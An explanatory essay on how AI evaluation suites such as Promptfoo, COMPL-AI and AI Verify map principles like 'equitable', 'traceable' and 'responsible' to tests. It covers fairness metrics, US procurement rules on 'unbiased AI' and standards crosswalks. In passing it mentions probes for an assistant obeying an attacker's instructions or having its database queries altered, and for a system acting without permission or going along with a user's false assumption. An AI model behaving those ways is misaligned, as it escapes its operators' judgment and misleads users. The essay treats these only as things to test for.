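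One of the Board's examples shows why records matter. In 2016 a judge ruled that Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities had violated due process by using an automated formula to allocate benefits. Idaho had not shown recipients the formula, which turned out to use flawed data, contain statistical errors and produce disproportionate results for different populations. Nobody could have found most of these faults by reading the formula's outputs one at a time.

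### Why equal error rates can be impossible

Simple arithmetic shows that some of these meanings conflict. Suppose half of the younger staff's claims contain an error, compared with a fifth of the older staff's. The model catches 80% of the faulty claims in each group, and 80% of the claims it holds in each group are faulty. With 1,000 claims from each group, the results are as follows.

| | Younger staff | Older staff |
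|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty claims held | 400 | 160 |
| Sound claims held | 100 | 40 |
| Share of held claims that are faulty | 80% | 80% |
| Share of faulty claims released | 20% | 20% |
| Share of sound claims held | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all claims held | 50% | 20% |

Held claims from younger and older people are equally likely to contain an error. But a younger person with a sound claim is four times as likely as an older one to have to wait for the money. If the model's inputs don't include age, it also treats claims that differ only in age identically.

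The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general result in 2017, in a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For each group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that are faulty. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of sound claims that the model holds, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of faulty claims that it releases. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of held claims that are faulty.

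The identity follows from counting claims. Faulty claims that the model holds make up p × (1 − FNR) of all claims in the group, and sound claims that it holds make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the share of held claims that are faulty, so the ratio of sound to faulty claims among those held is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the faulty share by this ratio gives the sound share, and dividing by 1 − p gives the identity. With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2, the FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, at a base rate of 50%, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, at a base rate of 20%.

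The office can equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure worse. It could hold another 120 sound claims from older staff, but then only half of the older staff's held claims would be faulty. It could instead bring the younger staff's rate down to 5% while keeping PPV at 80%, but the model would have to release 400 of their 500 faulty claims.

There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, equal PPV and FNR produce equal false positive rates. If the model never holds a sound claim, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates. The second exception includes perfect prediction, where the model also catches every faulty claim.

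The gap between the base rates of 50% and 20% may partly reflect how closely inspectors looked. If they have always checked younger people's claims more closely, they will have found more errors there. The identity also applies only to yes-or-no decisions that someone can later check, so it is little help in assessing a chatbot's career advice.

### The "Equitable" probes

Promptfoo uses three of these meanings on one page. In the overview, "equitable" has the official meaning of minimising unintended bias. In the introduction to the probes, it means that systems reduce "discriminatory outcomes across protected classes". The probes examine text.

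Promptfoo's *Bias Detection Plugins* describes how four of the bundle's five probes test for bias; the fifth looks for hateful content. The tool writes scenarios about hiring, healthcare, education and the workplace that are designed to elicit biased answers. A judge then passes or fails each response after checking it for stereotypes, discriminatory language, unfair recommendations based on demographics, and subtler preferences. One failing example says that older employees "typically struggle with new technology". The corresponding passing example recommends training suited to each person's experience, regardless of age.

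Grading answers one at a time is a reasonable way to find stereotypes but a poor way to find unequal treatment. Suppose a man and a woman with the same experience each ask an assistant what salary to request, and it suggests $85,000 to him and $78,000 to her. Each answer is polite and plausible, so a judge would notice the fault only by comparing the two.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a test on that comparison. It generates realistic, open-ended questions and varies a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or religion. They argue that existing benchmarks rely too much on templates and multiple-choice questions, which are suggestive and miss the complexity of real conversations. (BBQ, a well-known benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to check whether models fall back on stereotypes.)

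Paired testing and stereotype grading can disagree in either direction. An assistant that tells every user, young or old, that older people struggle with technology passes paired testing but fails Promptfoo's age probe. The assistant that gives salary advice could fail paired testing but pass stereotype grading.

The claims model should pass every probe in the bundle if its written reasons mentioned only missing receipts and wrong dates, even while it held 20% of one group's sound claims and 5% of the other's. The bundle also omits some groups. For example, Promptfoo has a probe for religious bias but does not include it under the "Equitable" heading. The default of five prompts per probe is as weak a basis for judging bias as for judging reliability.

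Running a bias test and fixing what it finds is a deliberate step to minimise unintended bias, so the probes do relate to the official principle, regardless of the score. A record of eight failures and the changes that followed may therefore be better evidence that a department follows its principle than a clean first result that nobody looked into.

### Whether anyone can measure a contested principle

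Some critics think the problem extends beyond the choice of probes. Ricky Mouser, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, makes this argument in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. People disagree about what fairness involves, and every metric includes some considerations and leaves out others, so whoever chooses the metric settles the moral trade-offs in advance. Mouser adds that researchers tend to reuse whichever metrics became popular, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Fairness also does not seem to have existed as a quantity before anyone tried to measure it. A rising "fairness" score can then look like moral agreement when no one has debated what fairness requires.

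The usual reply is that a tester can measure one conception of fairness once somebody has stated it. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, give the reply a usable form. They ask the designer of a test to specify three things: the harm or benefit at stake, the "morally arbitrary" factors that should make no difference to it, and the "morally decisive" factors that justify a difference. A system is fair in their sense, which they call fair equality of chances, if

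F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every d and every pair s and s′. F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, s and s′ are two values of the arbitrary factors, and d is a value of the decisive ones. In words, people who are alike in what matters have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to.

The formula's result for the claims model depends heavily on d. Here, the harm is having a claim held, and the arbitrary factor is age.

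- If the decisive factor is whether the claim is faulty, the formula requires equal error rates. The model fails, because it holds 20% of one group's sound claims and 5% of the other's.
- If nothing justifies a difference, the formula requires equal outcomes. The model fails again, at 50% against 20%.
- If everything on the claim form except age is decisive, the formula amounts to equal treatment, and a model that ignores age passes.

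The disagreement is now about which factors justify a delay, and a pay office and its staff can discuss that. Truong and colleagues say their framework does not settle such questions. They also warn that a factor can seem decisive while standing in for an arbitrary one. For example, giving better service to paying subscribers seems acceptable, but it disadvantages people who cannot afford to subscribe.

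They tried the framework on three widely used measures of stereotyping. One counts the words that mark out a less dominant group in descriptions of people. Another has a model complete a sentence such as "My friend is a baker and we..." 50 times, does the same for an accountant, and compares how positive the completions are. The last scores a story's words for emotions such as joy, fear and disgust, using ratings by psychologists. The three measures use scales that can't readily be compared, and none has a threshold above which a difference is unfair. None includes a decisive factor either. If a model writes a gloomier story about a janitor's day than an office worker's, the difference counts against the model, even though the janitor's hours and pay may be worse.

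Treating everyone alike can be a mistake. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that tested whether models recognise justified differences between groups. Capable models often failed these tests, and the results contradicted those of popular fairness benchmarks.

The reply answers the claim that measurement is impossible, but it requires the publisher to give up a convenient label. "The share of sound claims held, by age group" is measurable, and a critic can dispute whether it is the right thing to measure. If the publisher shortens it to "Equitable", readers who hold one of the other five conceptions will think the result is about theirs. Cronbach and Meehl had the same worry about psychologists who meant different things by aggressiveness.

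### Stating a theory is not enough

A test named after a specific conception can still fail to measure it. ETHICS, a widely cited dataset for testing language models, has categories named after three traditions in moral philosophy. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that its prompts do not test adherence to any of them. The deontology prompts test whether a model understands moral rules, the utilitarianism prompts test whether it can tell which of two situations is more pleasant, and the virtue ethics prompts test whether it can identify character traits.

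All three traditions can include rules, pleasure and character, but they differ in which they treat as basic. A rule utilitarian follows rules but chooses them by their consequences, so a prompt that checks only whether a model follows a rule cannot distinguish this view from deontology. Utilitarians can also value things other than pleasantness.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin then relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the three categories. They disagreed with the dataset's label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context to answer, and that 18% of the deontology prompts required only knowing what is physically impossible. The objection about rules doesn't depend on these figures, which could be off by several percentage points because each sample had only 100 prompts. The crowdworkers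 may also be right where the two trained philosophers disagreed with them.

The same requirement applies to a test of equity. To show that it measures equal treatment in particular, a suite needs some cases, like the salary question, where testing for equal treatment would give a different result from testing for, say, the absence of stereotypes.

### "Unbiased" in US government purchasing

US procurement rules define "unbiased" differently. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July, requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality"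 requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order gives examples of what it aims to prevent. One image model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. The first example is a factual error, while the second is unequal treatment in the ordinary sense. The administration's conception therefore overlaps with the older one more than their wording suggests. The order also lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults it attributes to DEI.

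Both senses now apply at the Pentagon. In a January 2026 speech, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared "Gone are the days of equitable AI" and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities, employed securely and lawfully (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In a memo that month, he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" to be established within 90 days as a primary criterion for purchases (quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*). Guidance dated 20 October makes compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles mandatory and supplies three templates for buyers and contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The department has not rescinded its own "Equitable" principle.

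The defence principle concerns *unintended* bias, whereas the neutrality principle forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A developer who discloses a partisan system prompt may therefore comply, while one who hides the same prompt does not. A test of outputs could not distinguish these two cases, because the models would give identical answers.

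#### Tests of political even-handedness

Several organisations have published tests related to neutrality. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source test that grades pairs of answers to politically opposed requests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Llama 4, scored 89% and 66% respectively. The test also measures how often models refuse and how often they acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* presents a separate test, based on the company's own definition of political bias and meant to mirror real use.

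In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The gap between its grades and the original judge's was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Promptfoo's own tests also differ on whether declining to answer counts as neutral. The *Politics Plugin*, which is not in the "Equitable" bundle, gives credit for refusing to take sides and for referring users to nonpartisan sources. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* presents 2,500 political statements and requires one clear sentence of agreement or disagreement with each. An assistant that always declines would do well on the plugin, but its responses to the other test could not be scored.

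Other researchers have given chatbots political quizzes written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the 62-question Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from Pew, and called them an imperfect proxy. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a forum post, points out that a model that scored exactly in the middle might be neutral, or might be biased towards centrism.

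Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* concludes that true neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it with any of eight techniques. The Defense Innovation Board similarly wrote in 2019 that no AI system is free of values. Defenders of the order can fairly reply that its neutrality principle doesn't require perfect neutrality, because it forbids only judgments that developers encode on purpose and conceal.

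#### Passing one sense and failing the other

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the average scores of different racial groups on a published exam. In Promptfoo's *Race Bias Plugin*, the example of a fair answer says that academic performance "varies among individuals" for many reasons, regardless of race. An assistant that gave only this reply would probably pass the race probe, but it would have withheld the figures, and the order specifically objects to suppressing facts about race. An assistant that reported the averages accurately would do better on truth-seeking, but a strict judge might fail it on the race probe, whose targets include "broad generalizations" about racial groups.

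Conversely, a test made of political prompts would not detect the salary assistant's bias, because the assistant could describe both sides of every tax debate, get its facts right, and still advise women to ask for lower salaries than men.

Each conception has a serious case behind it. A public agency has good reason to want the facts it asked for, and its staff cannot easily detect a slant that a developer quietly added. An applicant who gets worse advice because of her sex is harmed whether or not anyone intended it, and accurate statements about politics do not repair that harm. Each conception also depends on contestable judgments, such as which questions have factual answers or when an accurate generalisation becomes a stereotype. Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school suggests that even a facts-only tone may strike some users as biased. In August 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group,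 and three other organisations asked the government's central purchasing agency to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements from its draft contract terms because they considered them ill-defined.

Federal buyers will mostly check compliance by reading documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), says agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies may also request bias evaluations, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. A vendor can therefore supply everything required without submitting any test results for bias in either sense.

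## What a crosswalk between principles and tests asserts

"Equitable" has at least six meanings, and the publisher of a test suite chooses among them by deciding which tests to put under the word. A crosswalk records such choices in a table that links principles to tests, or the items of one framework to those of another. Promptfoo's list of probes for each defence principle is a short crosswalk. Researchers and public bodies have published longer ones for the EU's AI Act and for guidance from Singapore and the United States.

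Most crosswalks are little more than two columns of names or codes. Suppose a row has "Reliable" on the left and the probe for altered database queries on the right. The row could mean that resisting such attacks is the same as reliability, part of it, or a sign of it.

### What one row can mean

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) define a set of relations for such rows in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote this NIST guidance mainly for people who compare cybersecurity and privacy documents, but expect the approach to work for any type of information. The table applies their terms to the row above.

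| What the row may claim | NIST's term | Applied to "Reliable" and the database probe |
|---|---|---|
| Some connection | Concept crosswalk | The two have something to do with each other |
| Same meaning | Equal, or equivalent | To be reliable is to resist such attacks |
| Part of | Subset of, or integral to | Resisting such attacks is one part of being reliable |
| Overlap | Intersects with | Each covers something that the other does not |
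| Help | Supports | Resisting such attacks helps a system to be reliable |
| Place in a list | Parent-child | Promptfoo lists the probe under this heading |
| Evidence | No separate term | A pass makes it more likely that the system is reliable |

A "concept crosswalk" in this sense records only that a connection exists. Scarfone and colleagues warn that its users have to guess what the connection is, and must still read both documents to find out. They therefore want whoever makes a mapping to state whom it is for, why anyone would use it, and the reason for each row.

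Promptfoo's list is a parent-child mapping. Such a mapping is objective because it only records how a publisher arranged its own material, but for the same reason we can learn little else from it about how the probe relates to reliability.

A publisher who wants a passed test to count towards a claim about the system needs the last reading, in which the test result is evidence. Scarfone and colleagues come closest to this reading in an example of "supports", where the developer of encryption software maps test results to the requirements of a US government standard. But they define "supports" as helping to achieve something, and testing a system does not make it reliable. "Supports" fits better when the principle is a duty to test. For example, the Department of Defense promises to test the safety, security and effectiveness of its AI, and running the database probe helps to keep that promise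 whatever the result.

If a crosswalk says only that each test measures a necessary part of a principle, the results can justify concluding that a system falls short of the principle, but never that it meets it. For example, if resisting database attacks is a necessary part of reliability, one successful attack counts against the claim that a system is reliable, but passing the test doesn't show whether the system has the other parts of reliability.

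### Why overlaps do not carry through a chain

A test report may depend on a chain of rows, from a law to a principle, then to a technical requirement, then to a dataset. "Same meaning" carries through the chain, and so does "part of", because a part of a part belongs to the whole. Overlap need not carry through. For example, the set {1, 2} overlaps {2, 3}, which overlaps {3, 4}, but {1, 2} and {3, 4} have nothing in common.

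Promptfoo's "Traceable" heading comes close to this. With some simplification, let the numbers stand for four conditions:

1. Staff understand the technology.
2. Someone can audit the system.
3. Someone can trace an answer to its source.
4. The answers are true.

The official principle covers the first two, Promptfoo's paraphrase covers the second and third, and Promptfoo's probes cover the third and fourth. A system could pass every probe even if its operators had no idea how it worked and its makers had kept no records, although each step from principle to paraphrase to probes looks reasonable.

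When a chain mixes "part of" with overlap, the order matters. If a test overlaps a requirement that is part of a principle, the test also overlaps the principle, because whatever it shares with the requirement lies inside the principle. But if the test is part of a requirement that only overlaps the principle, the test may share nothing with the principle. For example, the principle could be {1, 2}, the requirement {2, 3} and the test {3}.

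Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. They also warn that software can automatically convert "part of" into "supports", but not "intersects with". That label does not record what the two items share, so an expert has to look at the pair again.

### From a law to a dataset

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) built a crosswalk and gave reasons for its links. They started from six of the seven ethical principles in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, leaving out accountability because the Act does not define it. They then searched the Act for requirements that someone could check on a large language model, assigned each to a principle, and looked for published benchmarks (standard sets of test material) that "suitably reflect" each requirement. The crosswalk links twelve requirements to 27 benchmarks.

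The fifth principle is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Under the Act, those who develop and use AI should involve a wide range of participants, promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoid discriminatory effects and unfair biases that EU or national law forbids. Guldimann and colleagues derived two requirements from this principle and assigned five benchmarks to them.

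| Requirement | Benchmark | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of bias | RedditBias | Whether the model represents sensitive groups differently |
| Absence of bias | BBQ | Prejudiced answers to questions that leave the facts unclear |
| Absence of bias | BOLD | Toxicity, sentiment and gender slant when the model continues passages from Wikipedia |
| Absence of discrimination | DecodingTrust (fairness test) | Whether the model's judgements about people's income depend on their sex |
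| Absence of discrimination | FaiRLLM | Whether people with different protected characteristics get the same recommendations |

The first step keeps the second half of the principle and drops most of the first half. No benchmark covers equal access or who took part in development. But the two requirements are parts of the principle, so a test that overlaps with either one also overlaps with the principle.

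The second step is more doubtful. "Discriminatory impacts" covers areas from hiring to policing, but the two benchmarks cover only guesses about income and a set of recommendations. None of the five tests whether the law prohibits the difference it finds.

The two requirements appear to be separate, since a model can rank high on one and low on the other. Among the nine open models in the study, Qwen1.5-72B had the highest score for absence of bias (0.84 out of 1) and the lowest for absence of discrimination (0.37). Llama 2-70B had the highest score for absence of discrimination (0.63) and the second lowest for absence of bias (0.68). COMPL-AI averages the two scores into one figure for the principle.

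Guldimann and colleagues also report what they could not test:

- **Human agency and oversight.** They read this principle as applying to society and to whole systems, and derived no requirement for a model from it.
- **Corrigibility.** The Act considers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. The researchers found no clear technical definition or benchmark for this, and it depends heavily on parts of a system other than the model.
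- **Explainability.** They found no adequate tool for explaining a language model's output and no rigorous way to measure how explainable it is.
- **Copyright and privacy.** They did include benchmarks here, but call them largely ineffective. Without the training data, a tester has to guess which books or personal details a model may have memorised. Every model got a perfect score for privacy.

Every model scored zero on traceability. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. The researchers therefore tested for watermarks, and no model came with one.

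They offer the suite as a way for developers to assess their own models and as a starting point for official standards. They state that it is not official auditing software and that its scores can't support firm conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist. They also chose breadth over depth, with only a few benchmarks for each requirement.

### Checks on documents and tests of models

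AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, links principles mostly to paperwork. Its *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025) covers 11 principles. For each, it lists outcomes, the processes that should achieve them, and the evidence that would show a company carried out those processes. The company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each process and can add an explanation.

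The May 2025 version has 112 of these checks. Eight apply only to traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications.

| Principle | Checks | Checks that apply to generative AI | Technical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability / reproducibility | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Robustness | 10 | 10 | 1 |
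| Fairness | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Data governance | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Accountability | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 112 | 104 | 5 |

These figures come from the PDF edition. The online version, on AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, lists 106 checks and divides them somewhat differently.

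The framework labels only five checks "technical testing". The evidence for the other 107 consists of documents such as policies, logs and training records, though some of these documents report on tests. The accompanying toolkit tests models that use tabular or image data for fairness, explainability and robustness, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. For generative AI, the framework suggests a separate tool, Project Moonshot.

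Most of AI Verify therefore concerns the organisation. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* says that the documents show that a company developed and deployed its system with processes designed to achieve the desired outcomes. Companies can use the results to demonstrate responsible AI, build trust and find gaps. This evidence suits principles such as accountability, which are about organisations, but it is a weaker basis for calling a system "robust" or "fair".

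The two technical tests under "Fairness" have little in common. For a traditional model, the owner chooses a fairness metric and compares error rates across groups, which is close to the "equal error rates" sense of "equitable". For a generative model, the owner runs benchmarks and red-teaming with prompts that may draw out harmful output, such as toxic statements about a group, which is close to the sense of "equitable" as the absence of stereotypes. Under one of the fairness checks, the owner is supposed to consult affected communities about the correct definition of fairness, but the framework applies this check only to traditional AI.

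The principle headings can also mislead. AI Verify defines reproducibility partly as a system's ability to "consistently perform its required functions under stated conditions" for a specific period, which is almost exactly how engineers define reliability. Yet most of the checks under it concern logs and version control, and a strategy for making the system "valid and reliable" appears under "Robustness". Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state whether they are comparing two items' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. The choice would change the answer here, because AI Verify's "reproducibility" matches NIST's "reliable" in wording, but a company satisfies it mostly by keeping records.

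One check under "Safety" is whether companies have documented how they plan to test systems at an experimental stage, for example with models of measurement error that "demonstrate construct validity for each metric". The required evidence is documents about the company's considerations and policy, so a company could tick "Yes" before validating any metric.

### One item through the NIST crosswalk

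IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) links AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the NIST framework that suggests actions for managing generative AI. It lists the codes of 212 actions, each next to the codes of one or more AI Verify checks. It doesn't give the type of relation or a reason for any row, so it is a concept crosswalk in the strict sense. Only 11 of the 212 actions are matched with a check that AI Verify labels as technical testing.

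For example, myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, a web page that lists the actions in short form, summarizes action MS-2.11-002 as "Conduct fairness assessments to measure systemic bias". The crosswalk maps this action to Fairness 7.2.1, the technical test for generative models. The test calls for the company to choose suitable benchmarks, prepare prompts, run them, carry out red-teaming, and have the relevant people decide whether the scores are acceptable. It does not specify a dataset, metric or threshold, so two companies could follow the same row and run entirely different tests.

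At best, the two items partly overlap. Prompts designed to elicit toxic output would probably not reveal a bias such as politely suggesting a lower salary to a woman than to a man.

The matches in the neighbouring rows are looser still. MS-2.11-001, also about fairness and bias, recommends benchmarks such as bias questions, but the crosswalk maps it to AI Verify's *safety* test, which covers false statements and general toxicity. MS-2.11-003 recommends that companies identify the classes of people, among others, who may be affected. The crosswalk maps it to checks on environmental impact, social impact and the consultation on the definition of fairness. The last of these applies only to traditional AI, although the NIST document is about generative AI.

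NIST publishes this crosswalk, but its *Crosswalk Documents* says that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework comprehensively covers the other. To be listed, a crosswalk must reflect NIST's framework accurately, link it to a resource that is free to use, and contain no advertising. NIST does not require evidence that following one framework achieves anything in the other.

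Crosswalks can also go out of date. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Several of its rows refer to section 12 of AI Verify, "Organisational Considerations", but the May 2025 version ends at section 11.

### Where the same word leads

Test suites can use the same heading, such as "robust" or "fair", for different tests. The next table shows the tests under each of those words in each suite.

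| Suite | "Reliable" or "robust" | "Equitable" or "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's defence bundles | Two probes for harmful or false content and five for security faults | Four probes for biased answers and one for hateful content |
| COMPL-AI | Questions with misspellings, dialect or new wording; small changes to a passage that should change the answer; logical consistency; self-contradiction | The five benchmarks listed earlier |
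| AI Verify, traditional AI | Accuracy with and without noise in the data | Error rates across groups |
| AI Verify, generative AI | Benchmarks of the owner's choice, for example with typos or synonyms added | Benchmarks and red-teaming of the owner's choice for harmful output |

COMPL-AI and AI Verify's test for generative models overlap on robustness, since both can alter the wording of benchmark questions, for example by adding typos, and check whether performance falls. Neither has much in common with Promptfoo's "Reliable" bundle, which tests whether an attacker can alter an assistant's database queries. An assistant could do well on either kind of test and badly on the other.

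Promptfoo and COMPL-AI both check text for stereotypes as part of their fairness tests, but Promptfoo generates new prompts for each system while COMPL-AI uses fixed datasets. COMPL-AI also includes comparisons between people, which Promptfoo's bundle lacks. Only AI Verify's test for traditional models compares error rates, and it does not apply to chatbots.

Similar tests also appear under different principles.

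| What the test looks for | Promptfoo | COMPL-AI | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Traceable and Reliable | Transparency | Safety |
| Hateful or toxic text | Equitable | Social and environmental well-being | Safety and Fairness |
| Obedience to an attacker's instructions | Governable | Technical robustness and safety | Security and Robustness |

A model that often states falsehoods could therefore lose marks for transparency in one suite, safety in another, and both traceability and reliability in the third. The meaning of "traceable" varies even more. Promptfoo checks for invented sources, COMPL-AI for watermarks, and AI Verify for logs and version histories. All three checks are sensible and fit the word to some degree, but a good result on one gives no reason to expect a good result on the others.

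These differences don't show that any of the suites is wrong. Their makers started from different texts, and an EU regulator has no obligation to use words as the Pentagon does. But a buyer who sees "Robustness: pass" in two reports needs to know which suite produced each one.

### What a crosswalk can establish

A good crosswalk lets readers trace what a test designer intended. A reader who wonders why COMPL-AI checks for watermarks can trace the row to the AI Act article behind it, read the researchers' reasoning, and disagree with it. IMDA's crosswalk consists only of codes, so readers have much less to dispute.

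Crosswalks also reveal gaps. COMPL-AI has no benchmark for its corrigibility and explainability requirements. IMDA's table maps no NIST action to any of AI Verify's 12 reproducibility checks. That could mean NIST's profile has little or nothing on reproducibility, or that the mappers left out weaker links, as Scarfone and colleagues recommend. The table does not indicate how complete it is, so readers have to check both documents to find out.

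A third use of a crosswalk is to translate between frameworks. A company that already follows NIST's profile can use IMDA's crosswalk to find the relevant pages of AI Verify quickly, even if it must then work out for itself how much of each check it has already satisfied.

An expert's reasoned match between a test and a principle is some evidence of validity. It helps show whether the test covers the right subject, and comparing the tests with the principle is how a reader would notice that the "Reliable" bundle leaves out effectiveness. But people make these matches by comparing descriptions, and a test's description can fit a principle perfectly even if the test does not work.

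COMPL-AI's privacy benchmark is an example. Its row looks like one of the better ones in the suite because the Act protects personal data, a model that has memorised personal data may disclose it, and the benchmark tries to extract memorised details such as email addresses. A panel of lawyers and engineers could have approved every step. The researchers had to run the benchmark to learn that it could not tell the models apart, since all 12 got full marks.

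## Whether the tests cover the whole principle

COMPL-AI's privacy benchmark matched its principle in design but failed in use. Even when every test in a suite works, together they may cover only a small part of the principle. Testing theorists use the term "content evidence" for evidence of how fully a test's tasks represent the construct and whether some of them measure something else.

To gather content evidence, which doesn't require running the test, the investigator divides the construct's definition into facets, the separate things it requires, and experts match each probe to a facet or to none. A facet with no probe is a gap, which leads to under-representation, while a probe that matches no facet is an intruder, which can cause irrelevant variance. If a spelling course teaches ten rules, and the final test covers four of them and adds two questions on punctuation, the test has six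 gaps and two intruders.

The experts should work separately and without seeing the publisher's headings, because someone who sees "Traceable" above a probe will look for a connection to traceability. They should also rate how much each facet matters, since ten probes for a minor facet can't make up for a missing major one. If the experts often disagree about where a probe belongs, the definition is probably too vague to test.

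Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, propose something similar for generative AI. They take 17 ethical principles and derive from each a set of criteria that tests should cover. For "do no harm", the criteria come from an existing taxonomy of harmful content, which includes threats of violence, promotion of eating disorders, and scams. A tester can then count how many of these types a suite tests.

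That count leaves out anything missing from the taxonomy behind it. The method also treats a system as a black box that receives text and returns content or a refusal. Accountability is one of the 17 principles, but a chatbot's replies don't show who will be held responsible for its mistakes.

### Traceable

The Department of Defense's wording of "traceable" has six parts to compare with Promptfoo's four probes. Three of the parts concern what personnel understand, and the other three concern what auditors can check.

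| Facet | Closest probe | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the technology | None | Asking them to predict what the system will do |
| Staff understand how its makers developed it | None | Interviews |
| Staff understand how to operate it | None | Watching them use it |
| Auditors can check the methods | None | Design and test records |
| Auditors can check the data sources | Invented sources, in part | Records of where the data came from |
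| Auditors can check the design procedure and documentation | None | The documents themselves |

The partial match depends on the system. The maintenance assistant answers from a library of manuals, so the library is one of its data sources, and a genuine citation lets a mechanic check the answer. But the probe doesn't show what data the underlying model was trained on.

The probes for false answers, misinformation and uncheckable claims fall outside the principle they are listed under. They may still be good tests under another heading, as the probe for false answers would be under "Reliable".

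Starting from Promptfoo's paraphrase would give almost the opposite result, because all four probes fit its requirement of "evidence-based review of outputs". The experts therefore have to agree on a text before they match anything to it. The department's text seems the right one, since the heading carries the department's name.

The Defense Innovation Board suggested documents that would fill several of the gaps. The makers of a system could write a datasheet for each dataset, recording how they collected and cleaned the data, which people it covers, and when others should stop using it. After release, the department could log who used the system and for what purpose. The Board's draft required only technical experts to understand the technology, but the adopted text requires this of "relevant personnel", so an auditor would have to interview more people than the engineers.

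Auditors have found failures of this kind. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* describes a GAO audit that compared the Department of Homeland Security's work with 11 key practices for AI. The department had not documented the origins of the data it used to develop software for detecting personal information, or assessed how reliable the data were. The software could have passed many output tests without revealing either omission.

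At the Pentagon, finding the people to interview may be difficult. An earlier GAO review, in December 2023, recommended that the department set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. The manager of a single system could probably name its staff, but the department would struggle to show that relevant personnel in general understand their systems.

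### Responsible

The official text of the "responsible" principle is entirely about people. The Defense Innovation Board called AI systems tools without legal or moral agency and described three layers of human responsibility. The first covers the people with authority over a system's design, purchase, testing and training. The second covers the commanders and operators who use the system in combat and need training and enough information about how it behaves. The third covers what happens afterwards, including holding people accountable for violations of the law of war.

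Promptfoo's four probes mostly concern the operators. If a system acts without permission, nobody can exercise judgment over the action first. If it goes along with a user's false assumption, the user has worse information to judge by. Responsible use depends on avoiding both failures, so it makes sense to test for them. But a system could pass all four probes even if nobody had decided who should approve its release or answer for its errors.

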